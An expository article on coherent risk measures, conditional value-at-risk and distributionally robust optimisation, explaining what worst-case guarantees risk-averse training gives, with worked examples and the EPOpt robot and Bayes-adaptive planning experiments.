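# When risk-averse training guarantees worst-case performance at deployment

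## Risk measures, sets of distributions and the meaning of a guarantee

Designers usually train a learning system to minimise its average loss over situations sampled from a distribution they choose, called the nominal distribution. Deployment rarely matches this distribution exactly, and a system with a low average loss can still do very badly in a few situations. People have therefore looked for training objectives that give stronger guarantees.

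Risk measures and distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) have separate histories. In finance and operations research, decision-makers replace the average loss with a risk measure, a rule that turns a random loss into one number and may count bad outcomes more heavily than good ones. DRO keeps the average but computes it under the worst probability distribution in some set. For a large class of risk measures, the two objectives are equal for a suitable set of distributions. An engineer who trains a robot to keep the average loss over its worst tenth of episodes low is therefore also training it to keep the worst-case average loss low over a specific set of other distributions, which the engineer can write down.

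*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) credits the worst-case approach to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied a newsvendor ordering stock while knowing only the mean and variance of demand. It credits the term "distributional robustness" to the statistician Peter Huber in 1981. The axioms for risk measures came from finance, where *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) justified four properties that a measure of risk should have. *Risk-Averse Optimization under Distributional Uncertainty with Rockafellian Relaxation* (Antil, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) mentions the link between the worst-case approach and risk measures in passing, as a well-known fact.

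### Coherent risk measures

Let $X$ be a random loss and let $\rho$ be a risk measure, such as the mean $E[X]$, the maximum or the value-at-risk. The value-at-risk at level $\alpha$ is the smallest number that the loss exceeds with probability at most $\alpha$. If a policy (a rule for choosing actions) has a value-at-risk of 10 at $\alpha = 0.05$, its loss exceeds 10 with probability at most 5%.

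A risk measure is coherent when it is

- monotone: if $X \le Y$ in every outcome, then $\rho(X) \le \rho(Y)$;
- translation-invariant: $\rho(X + c) = \rho(X) + c$ for any constant $c$;
- positively homogeneous: $\rho(\lambda X) = \lambda \rho(X)$ for any $\lambda > 0$;
- convex: $\rho(tX + (1-t)Y) \le t\rho(X) + (1-t)\rho(Y)$ for any $t$ between 0 and 1.

Monotonicity and translation invariance are hard to dispute. Convexity reflects the advice to diversify, since it requires the risk of a weighted average of two positions to be at most the same weighted average of their separate risks. Positive homogeneity is more debatable because it makes a bet of ten times the size exactly ten times as risky. Entropic risk, which comes from exponential utility, lacks this property. *On the Dual Representation of Coherent Risk Measures* (Ang, Sun and Yao, 2015) adds a technical condition called closedness,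 which requires that if a sequence of losses, each with risk at most zero, converges, its limit also has risk at most zero.

The axioms exclude some natural-looking objectives. One is the mean loss plus $\lambda$ times the root-mean-square size of the overshoots above the mean. Ang and colleagues show that this is coherent for $\lambda$ up to 1 but not beyond. Their counterexample is a gamble with loss $-1$ (a gain) with some small probability $p$ and loss 0 otherwise. With $\lambda = 2$ and $p = 0.1$, its risk is about $+0.09$, while a certain loss of 0 has risk 0. The objective therefore ranks a possible gain with no possible loss below a certain outcome of zero, and a system trained on it could turn down improvements just because they are uncertain.

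### Conditional value-at-risk

The most common risk measure in this subject is conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at level $\alpha$, the average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. It equals the mean loss at $\alpha = 1$ and approaches the maximum loss as $\alpha$ shrinks towards zero. Much of the literature indexes it by the confidence level $1 - \alpha$ instead, so a "95 per cent CVaR" averages the worst 5 per cent of outcomes.

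Averaging a tail sounds awkward to optimise, because the tail itself changes whenever the policy does. R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev removed the difficulty in 2000 with a formula for continuous losses, and Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, extended it to all loss distributions:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \min_{b} \left\{ b + \frac{1}{\alpha} E[\max(X - b, 0)] \right\}.$$

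Here $b$ is a threshold. Raising it by a small amount $\varepsilon$ adds $\varepsilon$ to the first term and subtracts about $\varepsilon P(X > b)/\alpha$ from the second. These changes cancel when the loss exceeds $b$ with probability $\alpha$, so the best threshold is the value-at-risk. At that threshold, the expression equals the value-at-risk plus $1/\alpha$ times the expected excess over it. In training, minimising over the policy's parameters and $b$ together gives the same answer as minimising CVaR itself. The joint problem is convex if the loss is convex in the parameters.

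The extension to all distributions matters because simulators and datasets give finite lists of outcomes, and the worst 40 per cent of a list may end partway through an item. Rockafellar and Uryasev count only as much of that item's probability as is needed to make up $\alpha$. Averaging all losses at or above the value-at-risk gives a different number in such cases and is not a coherent risk measure.

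### From a risk measure to a set of distributions

A DRO problem has the form

$$\min_{x} \ \sup_{P' \in \mathcal{P}} \ E_{P'}[\ell(x, Z)],$$

where $x$ is the decision, $Z$ the uncertain quantity, $\ell$ the loss and $\mathcal{P}$ the ambiguity set, a set of probability distributions over which one takes the worst case. It sits between two older approaches. Stochastic programming fixes a single distribution and is sensitive to mistakes in it. Robust optimisation drops probabilities and guards against the worst single value of $Z$, which Kuhn and colleagues note can be too conservative for practical use. Everything in DRO turns on the choice of $\mathcal{P}$. One can fix a few moments, as Scarf did, or take all distributions within some distance of a reference distribution.

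A coherent risk measure comes with an ambiguity set already attached. Write $P$ for the nominal distribution and $Q$ for a weight on each outcome that is never negative and averages 1 under $P$. Multiplying the nominal probabilities by $Q$ gives a new probability distribution, under which the expected loss is $E[XQ]$. By the dual representation theorem, $\rho$ is coherent (with closedness included) exactly when there is a non-empty, closed, convex set $\mathcal{Q}$ of such weights with

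$$\rho(X) = \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} E[XQ] \quad \text{for every } X.$$

The set is unique and is called the risk envelope. Ang and colleagues point out that a version of this result for finitely many outcomes long predates the term "coherence", citing Huber's 1981 book. Artzner and his co-authors brought the result into finance.

Why should convexity produce a set of distributions? A closed convex function is the upper envelope of all the affine functions that lie below it, much as the surface of a bowl is the envelope of its tangent planes. An affine function of a random loss has the form $E[XQ] - c$, with $Q$ some weight on outcomes (possibly negative, at this stage) and $c$ a constant. So convexity and closedness already make $\rho(X)$ a supremum of terms $E[XQ] - c$, and the other axioms tidy up the terms:

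1. Positive homogeneity removes the constants. If $E[XQ] - c \le \rho(X)$ holds for all $X$, it holds for $\lambda X$. Divide by $\lambda$, let $\lambda$ grow, and the constant vanishes, leaving $E[XQ] \le \rho(X)$. Setting $X = 0$ shows that $c$ was never negative, so dropping it only raises the affine function.
2. Translation invariance makes $Q$ average 1. A certain loss of $k$ has risk $k$, so $kE[Q] \le k$ for positive and negative $k$ alike, and that leaves only $E[Q] = 1$.
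3. Monotonicity makes $Q$ non-negative. Suppose $Q$ were negative on some event of positive probability. A loss of $-1$ on that event and 0 elsewhere has risk at most zero, yet $E[XQ]$ would be positive, which contradicts the inequality in step 1.

The risk measure is therefore a supremum of expectations over a set of probability distributions. Conversely, any such supremum satisfies all four axioms, because each expectation satisfies them and taking the supremum preserves them. Without positive homogeneity, the constants remain as a separate penalty for each distribution, as in entropic risk.

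For CVaR the envelope is simple. It contains every weight with $0 \le Q \le 1/\alpha$ and $E[Q] = 1$, so no outcome's probability grows by more than a factor of $1/\alpha$. Ang and colleagues give a proof that fits in a few lines. For any such $Q$ and any threshold $b$,

$$E[XQ] = b + E[(X-b)Q] \le b + \frac{1}{\alpha}E[\max(X-b,0)],$$

so no weight in the set beats the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula. Putting weight $1/\alpha$ on the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes and zero on the rest attains it.

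### Five models and two policies

Suppose an engineer has five candidate models of the world, considers them equally likely, and has computed the expected loss of two policies in each.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal probability | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Loss of policy A | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 14 |
| Worst probabilities for A, $\alpha = 0.4$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
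| Loss of policy B | 12 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Worst probabilities for B, $\alpha = 0.4$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both policies have mean loss 5.6, so average-case training ranks them equally. At $\alpha = 0.4$ the envelope allows each model's probability to grow by a factor of up to 2.5, from 0.2 to 0.5. The worst allowed distribution for policy A puts half the probability on model 4 and half on model 5, for an expected loss of $(8 + 14)/2 = 11$, which is also the average over A's worst 40 per cent. For policy B, the worst distribution puts half on model 1 and half on model 2, for an expected loss of 9, so CVaR training ranks B higher. The set of allowed distributions is the same for both policies, but the worst distribution in it depends on the policy.

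Changing $\alpha$ changes how much probability can pile up on policy A's worst model.

| $\alpha$ | Highest probability for one model | Worst probabilities for A | CVaR of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 each | 5.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 on model 5, 0.4 on model 4, 0.2 on model 3 | 9.6 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 on model 5, 0.5 on model 4 | 11 |
| 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.67 on model 5, 0.33 on model 4 | 12 |
| 0.2 or less | 1 | all on model 5 | 14 |

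In the row for $\alpha = 0.5$, model 3 is split, with half of it falling inside the worst 50 per cent. The last row matters most for safety. If the real world turns out to be model 5, policy A loses 14, its maximum, and CVaR reaches 14 only when $\alpha$ is 0.2 or less. In general, an outcome of nominal probability $p$ can receive probability at most $p/\alpha$, so $\alpha$ must be at most $p$ for the envelope to contain the distribution that makes this outcome certain. If the designer gives a disaster scenario one chance in a million, covering it requires an $\alpha$ of one in a million or less, and at that level the objective is practically the maximum loss.

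A larger $\alpha$ still gives some guarantee when losses are never negative, because an outcome of probability $p$ can then have a loss of at most $\alpha/p$ times the CVaR. For model 5 at $\alpha = 0.4$, this bound is 22 and the true loss is 14. The mean alone gives a looser bound of 28.

A designer may hedge by training on half the mean plus half the CVaR. Averaging two risk measures averages their envelopes, so at $\alpha = 0.4$ each model's probability must lie between 0.1 and 0.35, and policy A scores 8.3. The lower limit stays at 0.1 however small $\alpha$ gets, so the mixture does not cover "model 5 for certain" at any $\alpha$. A designer tuning the mixture for average performance can easily miss this.

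Reweighting can also backfire. If the loss of 14 came from a bug in the simulator, CVaR training at $\alpha = 0.4$ would put half of its weight on that erroneous loss. Antil and colleagues argue that worst-case methods in general are well suited to shifts between training and deployment but poorly suited to contaminated data.

### Why value-at-risk has no such set

Value-at-risk resembles CVaR and was already part of financial regulation when Rockafellar and Uryasev wrote, but it has no dual representation as a worst-case expectation over a set of distributions. The five models are enough to prove this. At $\alpha = 0.4$, a policy that loses 1,000 in one model and 0 in the other four has a value-at-risk of 0, because the probability of a loss above 0 is 0.2, which is below 0.4. If value-at-risk had a dual representation, every distribution in the set would have to give the losing model probability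 zero, or the worst-case expectation would be positive. The same argument applies to each of the five models in turn, so every distribution would have to give all five probability zero, which is impossible.

Value-at-risk fails the convexity axiom. *Safe RL*, a set of summer-school slides by the computer scientist Marek Petrik (2023), gives an example with two stocks and three equally likely states. Stock 1 has losses of $-1, -1, 0$ and stock 2 has losses of $0, 2, -2$. At $\alpha = 0.4$ their values-at-risk are $-1$ and $0$. A portfolio with three quarters in stock 1 and the rest in stock 2 has losses of $-0.75, -0.25, -0.5$, and so a value-at-risk of $-0.5$. Convexity allows at most the weighted average of the two stocks' values-at-risk, which is $-0.75$, so diversifying has made the measured risk worse.

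Training on value-at-risk therefore gives a guarantee about how often the loss passes a threshold under the nominal distribution, but not about expected loss under any other distribution. CVaR is never below value-at-risk at the same $\alpha$, so a policy with a low CVaR also has a low value-at-risk, but a policy with a low value-at-risk can still have a high CVaR.

### Outcomes of probability zero

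Every distribution in a risk envelope is a reweighting of the nominal distribution $P$, so any event that is impossible under $P$ stays impossible under every distribution in the set. This property is called absolute continuity. Because of it, even the maximum, the most conservative coherent risk measure, is only the highest loss that $P$ can produce. Suppose there is a sixth model, in which policy A loses 1,000, and the engineer did not think of it. Its nominal probability is zero, so policy A's CVaR at $\alpha = 0.4$ is still 11 and rises only to 14 as $\alpha$ goes to zero.

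Antil and colleagues warn that extreme outcomes may fall outside the support of the assumed distribution, so this problem is practical as well as formal. One response is to add the missing scenario to the nominal distribution with a small probability, but someone has to think of it first. Another is to build the ambiguity set differently. Scarf's set, which contains all distributions with a given mean and variance, can cover outcomes that nobody has sampled. However, Kuhn and colleagues observe that sets of this kind always include implausible distributions too. Computing the worst case also requires knowing the loss at points outside the nominal distribution's support, and training on nominal samples does not provide that information.

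### Three meanings of "guarantee"

When somebody claims that risk-averse training guarantees worst-case performance, the claim could be any of three, and they need quite different support.

A guarantee could mean that a policy's CVaR equals its worst expected loss over the corresponding set of distributions. This equality is a theorem that holds for each policy, good or bad, but it does not by itself establish anything about an actual deployment.

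The guarantee could be a bound. If policy A has a CVaR of 11, its expected loss is at most 11 under every distribution in the envelope. This follows directly from the equality and holds even if training did not find the best policy. It does require a correct value for the CVaR, which a finite sample gives only approximately. The bound also applies only to expected loss. Under the distribution that puts half the probability on model 4 and half on model 5, the expected loss is 11, but the actual loss is 14 half the time.

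The claim could also be that the deployment distribution lies in the set. For CVaR, this means that no outcome is more than $1/\alpha$ times as probable at deployment as it was in training. If the five models occur at deployment with probabilities 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4, the largest ratio is 2, which is within the limit of 2.5 at $\alpha = 0.4$, and policy A's expected loss is 8.2, below the bound of 11. If the probabilities are 0, 0, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the largest ratio is 4, so the bound no longer applies, and the expected loss is 12.4. The engineer cannot determine from the training computation which of these deployments will occur. That requires evidence about the world, and without it the system can fail even though the equality and the bound are both true.

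It is also easy to mistake what the deployment distribution ranges over. A company that ships a thousand robots to a thousand warehouses may face a mixture of models, but a single system deployed in a single world faces one model with probability 1. The envelope includes that distribution only if $\alpha$ is no larger than the model's nominal probability.

### Sequential decisions

Most of the systems at issue act many times, and each action changes what comes next. The standard description is a Markov decision process (MDP), which Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, sets out as a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a reward for each step, a transition model and a distribution over starting states. The transition model gives the probabilities of the next state given the present state and action. A policy may look at the whole history or at the current state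 alone, and it may choose at random. With costs in place of rewards, a run of states $s_0, s_1, \dots$ and actions $a_0, a_1, \dots$ produces the total discounted cost

$$C = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t c(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1,$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ makes later costs count for less. The policy and the transition model together determine how probable each run is, so $C$ is a random loss. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which is learning a policy from trial and error, minimises its mean.

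Petrik's running example is a farmer who sprays pesticide against a pest and gets one episode a year. The weather is a source of outcome randomness (called aleatory uncertainty in the slides) because it would vary by chance even if the farmer knew everything about the farm. The pest's response to the pesticide is a source of model uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty, because it is fixed but the farmer does not know it. One can apply CVaR to either kind of uncertainty, and the choice determines which kind it protects against.

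Suppose one policy costs 0 or 10 each year with equal chance, under a model the farmer is sure of. A second policy costs 0 every year under one model and 10 every year under another, and the farmer finds both models equally plausible. For a single year, the two cost distributions are identical. Over twenty years, the first policy's average yearly cost is very likely near 5, while the second's is either 0 or 10. If the farmer computes the expected yearly cost within each model and then takes CVaR at $\alpha = 0.5$ across models, the first policy scores 5 and the second scores 10. The risk envelope in that calculation contains reweightings of the models, which are easy to interpret as different deployments. When CVaR is applied to the cost within one known model, the envelope instead contains reweightings of that model's random outcomes.

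Reweighting the randomness within a run is harder to interpret, because in an MDP the nominal distribution over runs depends on the policy. Rockafellar and Uryasev assume throughout that the distribution of the random quantities does not depend on the decision. The five models satisfied this assumption, since the engineer gave them the same probabilities whichever policy was running. When $X$ is the total cost of a run, the assumption fails, because changing the policy changes which runs occur and how often. The equality still holds for each policy, but each policy now has its own set of distributions, so the policies are no longer evaluated against one fixed set of possible environments. Some reweightings do not correspond to any environment. For example, if a policy flips a coin to choose between a safe action and a dangerous one, the worst-case reweighting can make the coin come up "dangerous"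 more often, which no change in the environment can do.

When costs accumulate over several steps, the risk measure can be static or nested. Static risk applies the measure once, to the total cost, while nested risk applies it again at every step, to the cost still to come. The two agree for the mean but not for CVaR. Suppose a process has two steps, each costing 0 or 1 on a fair coin flip, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and no discounting. The total is 2 with probability 1/4 and 1 with probability 1/2, so the static CVaR, the average over the worst half of the runs, is 1.5. The nested CVaR is 2, because each step on its own has a CVaR of 1. The two values differ because the static envelope allows the probability of a run to double, while the nested envelope allows the probability of each flip to double, which raises the probability of two costly flips from 1/4 to 1.

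One can compute nested risk backwards from the last step, as with ordinary expected cost, and the reweighting at each step changes the transition probabilities out of the current state. Its drawbacks, according to Petrik, are that it approximates static risk poorly and is difficult to interpret. It can also give different values to two policies with the same distribution of total cost. In the coin example, the nested CVaR is 2, but it would be 1.5 if a single draw at the start determined the total, with the same probabilities for 0, 1 and 2.

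## Training on the worst simulated environments

Engineers who train robots in simulation face model uncertainty because the simulator's friction, masses and motor properties never quite match those of the real machine. A neural network can come to rely on details that hold only in the simulator. One remedy is domain randomisation, which trains a policy on many simulators with randomly varied physics and minimises its average loss across them. Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, kept the random simulators but trained only on the worst runs. The method is ten years old and they tested it only on small simulated bodies, but it is a good first case because the designer fixes the distribution over simulators in advance and the choice of policy cannot change it.

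### The algorithm

EPOpt, short for Ensemble Policy Optimization, needs a starting policy, a distribution over the simulator's physical parameters and a fraction $\alpha$. It then repeats these steps:

1. Draw 240 simulators from the distribution.
2. Run the current policy once in each simulator, for up to 1,000 time steps, and record the total loss of each run.
3. Find the threshold that separates the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the runs from the rest.
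4. Discard every run below the threshold. At $\alpha = 0.1$, 24 runs remain.
5. Update the policy once from the remaining runs with a policy-gradient method, which makes actions that led to lower losses more likely.

At $\alpha = 1$ the fourth step discards nothing, and EPOpt is plain domain randomisation.

Training was unstable when $\alpha$ was small from the start, because penalising bad runs and ignoring good ones limits exploration. Rajeswaran and colleagues therefore ran the first 100 of 200 iterations at $\alpha = 1$. The update also needs a baseline, an estimate of the expected loss that it subtracts from the actual loss. Without one, performance fell quickly once $\alpha$ dropped to 0.1. The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula helps explain this, since it counts only the part of a bad run's loss above the threshold $b$.

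### The guarantee for a simulator drawn once

Write $m$ for a simulator, $P$ for the designer's distribution over simulators and $C$ for the total loss of a run. In each simulator, a policy $\pi$ has an expected loss $L_\pi(m) = E[C \mid m]$. The objective that Rajeswaran and colleagues state is the CVaR of $L_\pi(m)$ across simulators. By the dual representation of CVaR,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L_\pi(m)) = \max_{P' \le P/\alpha} E_{m \sim P'}\big[E[C \mid m]\big].$$

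The right-hand side is the worst expected total loss over deployments that draw one simulator from a reweighted distribution $P'$, keep it for the whole run and leave the probabilities inside it unchanged. Physics that changed at every step would need a different calculation. The constraint $P' \le P/\alpha$ does not depend on $\pi$, so the set of deployments is the same for every policy, and a policy that minimises the left-hand side also minimises the worst expected loss over that set.

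The set contains every deployment in which no group of simulators is more than $1/\alpha$ times as common as in training. For example, if a robot's torso mass follows a normal distribution with mean 6 and standard deviation 1.5, cut off at 3 and 9, and $\alpha = 0.1$, the set includes a fleet whose masses follow the heaviest tenth of this distribution, from about 7.8 to 9. It does not include a deployment on just one robot with a mass of exactly 8.5. A small enough $\alpha$ would cover each of the five models, but under a continuous distribution every individual simulator has probability zero, so no positive $\alpha$ covers any particular robot.

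A weaker guarantee still holds if similar simulators give similar losses. A robot's expected loss is then close to the average over a region of simulators around it, and the original guarantee bounds this average if the region has probability at least $\alpha$. But the region has to be large. With four independent parameters and $\alpha = 0.1$, a box that covers the same share of each parameter's probability must cover about 56 per cent of each, because $0.56^4 \approx 0.1$. This share rises with each additional parameter.

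If a single robot's deployment draws the simulator from $P$ itself, the probability that its expected loss exceeds the CVaR is at most $\alpha$, because the CVaR is never below the value-at-risk. This guarantee is probably more useful for a single robot, but it assumes that the training distribution is right. If deployment makes bad simulators $1/\alpha$ times as common, the probability can rise by the same factor, and the CVaR then bounds only the average loss.

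### The hopper and half-cheetah experiments

Rajeswaran and colleagues used two simulated robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator. The hopper is a flat robot with four body parts and three joints that must hop forward as fast as possible. The half-cheetah has two legs and runs. The policy was a neural network with two hidden layers of 64 units. Both tasks reward speed and staying upright. The loss here is minus the total reward, so more negative values are better.

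In the first experiment, only the hopper's torso mass varied. Policies trained at a single mass of 3, 6 or 9 became unstable when the mass changed slightly, and the hopper fell over. A policy trained with $\alpha = 0.1$ on the mass distribution described above stayed upright across the whole range, with almost no loss of performance at any one mass.

The next experiment varied four parameters: torso mass, ground friction (1.5 to 2.5), joint damping (1 to 4) and joint inertia (0.5 to 1.5). The hopper was then tested on a grid of parameter values without further training.

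| Training | Mean loss | Standard deviation | Loss exceeded in 10% of tests | Loss exceeded in 5% of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One simulator, mean parameters | −1,710 | 1,140 | −414 | −352 |
| $\alpha = 1$ | −3,224 | 1,060 | −1,354 | −1,198 |
| $\alpha = 0.5$ | −3,122 | 1,009 | −1,196 | −984 |
| $\alpha = 0.2$ | −3,097 | 665 | −1,833 | −1,527 |
| $\alpha = 0.1$ | −3,063 | 579 | −2,848 | −1,618 |
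| $\alpha = 0.05$ | −2,889 | 502 | −2,633 | −1,662 |

Most of the gain in the mean comes from using many simulators. Selecting bad runs at $\alpha = 0.1$ then lowers the mean by about 5 per cent and more than doubles the performance that the hopper reaches in 90 per cent of tests. At $\alpha = 0.5$, however, the tail is slightly worse than under plain domain randomisation, and even at $\alpha = 0.1$ the hopper does badly in the worst twentieth of tests.

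The guarantee probably does not explain these results. Mass and friction are each limited to within two standard deviations of their means. If the grid spreads the tests evenly over just these two ranges, the corner combinations are almost 20 times as common in testing as in training, but $\alpha = 0.1$ allows only a factor of 10. Some of the measured robustness therefore comes from how the network generalises.

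In a more direct test of the same point, Rajeswaran and colleagues trained a hopper policy with the mass fixed at 6 and the other three parameters varying, then tested it at other masses. The policy coped with a broad range of masses, though a narrower range than when the mass also varied in training. A mass of 7 had probability zero in this training distribution, so no reweighting of the distribution could have included it.

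The half-cheetah experiment used the same design with different parameter ranges, such as friction between 0.3 and 0.7. The policy trained at $\alpha = 0.1$ again performed well across the simulators in the training distribution. The results map performance over parameter values but, unlike the hopper results, don't break it down by $\alpha$, so they are not enough to confirm how mean and tail performance trade off.

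### Selecting runs instead of simulators

The stated objective ranks simulators by expected loss, but the algorithm ranks single runs. A run can fall in the worst tenth because of a heavy torso, an awkward starting position or the random noise that the policy adds to its actions. With one run per simulator, the algorithm cannot separate these causes. It therefore estimates the CVaR of the total loss $C$, which mixes outcome randomness with model uncertainty.

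In a small example, simulators A and B are equally likely and $\alpha = 0.5$. In A a policy loses 0 or 12 with equal probability, for an expected loss of 6, and in B it always loses 7. The CVaR over simulators is 7, the expected loss in B. The worst half of the runs consists of all those that lose 12 and half of those that lose 7, so the CVaR over runs is 9.5. Half of the data selected by run therefore comes from unlucky runs in A, the simulator with the lower expected loss.

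The CVaR over runs is never the smaller of the two. Take any weight $Q(m)$ that the simulator-level calculation allows, and give it to every run in simulator $m$. This is an allowed weighting of runs, and it gives the same expected loss:

$$E[Q(m)C] = E\big[Q(m)E[C \mid m]\big].$$

The maximum over all weightings of runs includes these and others besides, so

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) \ge \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(E[C \mid m]).$$

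A policy with a CVaR of 9.5 over runs therefore still has an expected loss of at most 9.5 under every allowed reweighting of the simulators. But this bound can be loose, as it is here, where the policy's CVaR over simulators is only 7. Minimising the bound can also select a different policy. A policy that always loses 8 in both simulators has a CVaR of 8 on either measure, which is better than the original policy's 9.5 over runs but worse than its 7 over simulators.

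The better measure depends on the deployment. Rigter (2022) notes in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that using the expected loss in each model is natural when a policy runs many times, because luck averages out across runs. If one bad run can injure somebody, the loss in each individual run matters. Hau, Petrik and colleagues (2022) consider a third objective in *RASR*, which applies the risk measure within each model and then again across models. With CVaR, the original policy scores 12 in A and 7 in B, so it scores 12 overall.

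To optimise the stated objective, an engineer could run the policy many times in each simulator, average the losses and rank the averages, but this would take many more runs. It might have changed little for the hopper. At $\alpha = 0.1$, in most simulators, the loss that the trained policy exceeded in a tenth of its runs was close to its mean loss, so the two measures should also be close.

### Updating the distribution from real data

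Both versions of the guarantee start from the designer's distribution, which may be badly wrong. EPOpt can revise it with data from the target system:

1. Run the current policy on the target and record the states and actions.
2. Draw candidate simulators $m_i$ from some sampling distribution $S$.
3. Weight each candidate by $\Pr(\text{recorded run} \mid m_i) \times P(m_i)/S(m_i)$, where the first factor is the probability that simulator $m_i$ would produce the recorded transitions.
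4. Fit a new distribution to the weighted candidates, and train the policy again on simulators drawn from it.

Rajeswaran and colleagues tested this on a target hopper, also simulated, whose mass and friction were far from most of the initial distribution. After 5 runs on the target, the loss was below −2,500, which roughly means hopping for a whole episode without falling. After 11 runs the policy was good, while training from scratch on the target would have taken more than 20,000 runs.

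The update changes what the guarantee covers, because the factor $1/\alpha$ now applies to the revised distribution. As data accumulate, this distribution and the set it covers both narrow. This helps if some simulator in the family matches the target. If none does, the distribution can concentrate on the closest match and stop covering deployments that the original distribution covered. Rajeswaran and colleagues also warn that sampling candidates from the prior performs poorly when the true parameters have very low prior probability, and that the computation becomes heavy as the number of parameters increases.

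### Why a fixed unknown model is hard to plan for

EPOpt improves its policy in small local steps, so it may never find the best one. A poor policy still has a guarantee, but a weak one, because its CVaR is high. Finding the best policy is hard even when the designer knows every candidate model exactly.

A multi-model MDP is a finite list of MDPs with the same states and actions, together with a probability for each. One of them is the true model throughout. When $\alpha = 1$, the aim is to find a policy with the lowest expected loss averaged over the list. When $\alpha$ is small enough, the aim is to find one with the lowest expected loss in the worst model. Grand-Clément reports that both problems are NP-hard even with only two models, so a fast general algorithm is very unlikely to exist. The difficulty comes from the transition probabilities. When the models differ only in their rewards,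 one can average the rewards and solve a single ordinary MDP.

One can solve an ordinary MDP backwards from the last step, because the best action in a state depends only on what can happen next. Su and Petrik (2024), in *Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming*, explain why this fails with several models. Being in a particular state is evidence about the model, since some models lead there more often than others. The strength of this evidence depends on the earlier actions, and the best earlier actions depend on the later ones. Their algorithm works forwards to compute the probability of each combination of model and state under the current policy, then works backwards to improve the actions, using these probabilities as weights. It repeats these two steps, and the policy never gets worse, but it can stop at a local optimum.

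*On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2026) gives sharper results for the worst case over a finite list of environments and a fixed number of steps. If the policy sees the state and may use its whole history, deciding whether it can reach a given worst-case value is PSPACE-complete, meaning as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. If the policy uses only the current state and the time, the problem is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. Polynomials appear because the probability of a run is a product of action probabilities, so each environment's expected loss is a polynomial in them, and all these losses must stay below the same bound.

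### Policies that identify the model

EPOpt's network acts on the current state alone, so it must use the same behaviour in every simulator. A policy with memory can use earlier steps to identify the simulator it is in. Suppose a robot takes 20 steps on a floor that is equally likely to be dry or wet, and its current state looks the same on both. Gait 1 has a loss of 0 per step on a dry floor and 2 on a wet one, and gait 2 has the reverse. Without memory, the best worst-case policy chooses a gait at random at every step, for an expected loss of 20 on either floor. A policy that tries gait 1 once and switches if that step incurs a loss has a total loss of 0 on the dry floor and 2 on the wet one. At $\alpha = 0.5$, memory reduces the CVaR over simulators from 20 to 2.

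This depends on the trial step doing little harm. If a wrong first step could break the robot, a risk-averse policy might do better to avoid the trial and accept a mediocre gait. Good policies with memory can also be hard to find. In their own tests, Su and Petrik's policies without memory did better than existing algorithms that use the history.

The standard way to plan with memory is to turn the problem into a Bayes-adaptive MDP, whose state includes the history so far and therefore the current probability of each model. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, minimised the CVaR of the total loss in such an MDP. They showed that this CVaR is the worst expected loss when an adversary may multiply the initial probability of each model $m$ by a factor $\delta(m)$, and each transition probability within it by a factor $\xi_m$, provided that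 for every model and every run

$$\delta(m)\,\xi_m(s_0,a_0,s_1)\,\xi_m(s_1,a_1,s_2)\cdots\xi_m(s_{H-1},a_{H-1},s_H) \le \frac{1}{\alpha}.$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps. Model uncertainty and outcome randomness thus share one budget of $1/\alpha$. In the example with simulators A and B, the budget is a factor of 2. Using it to make B certain gives an expected loss of 7. Using it instead to make A's bad outcome certain, with A and B still equally likely, gives $(12 + 7)/2 = 9.5$, which is the CVaR over runs.

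Rigter and colleagues treated planning as a game against this adversary and searched for a policy with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores promising sequences of moves by repeated simulation. They tested this method on two small tasks. In a betting game, the player starts with 10 units of money and may bet in each of six rounds without knowing the probability of winning. In a navigation task, a car crosses a road network whose four road types have unknown travel times. In the table, loss is the money lost in the betting game and the travel time in the navigation task, plus 80 if the car fails to arrive.

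| Task | $\alpha$ used in planning | Mean loss | CVaR at $\alpha = 0.2$ | CVaR at $\alpha = 0.03$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betting | 1 | −49.4 | −7.1 | 10.0 |
| Betting | 0.2 | −36.8 | −10.1 | 10.0 |
| Betting | 0.03 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Navigation | 1 | 29.8 | 58.5 | 74.4 |
| Navigation | 0.2 | 41.7 | 52.2 | 61.1 |
| Navigation | 0.03 | 50.4 | 54.6 | 56.5 |

At $\alpha = 0.03$ the player almost never bets, which protects the 10 units but gives up an average gain of 49. The improvement in betting at $\alpha = 0.2$ is only about twice its standard error, while the navigation results are much clearer.

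The betting game also shows why the model has to stay fixed within a run. The average probability of winning a round is 10/11. A planner that treats this average as the true probability calculates the chance of six losses in a row as less than one in a million. But the full prior includes games that are nearly unwinnable, so one loss makes another more likely, and the chance of six in a row is about 1.9 per cent. Rigter and colleagues tested a planner that used the average model, and at $\alpha = 0.03$ the worst 3 per cent of its games ended with no money.

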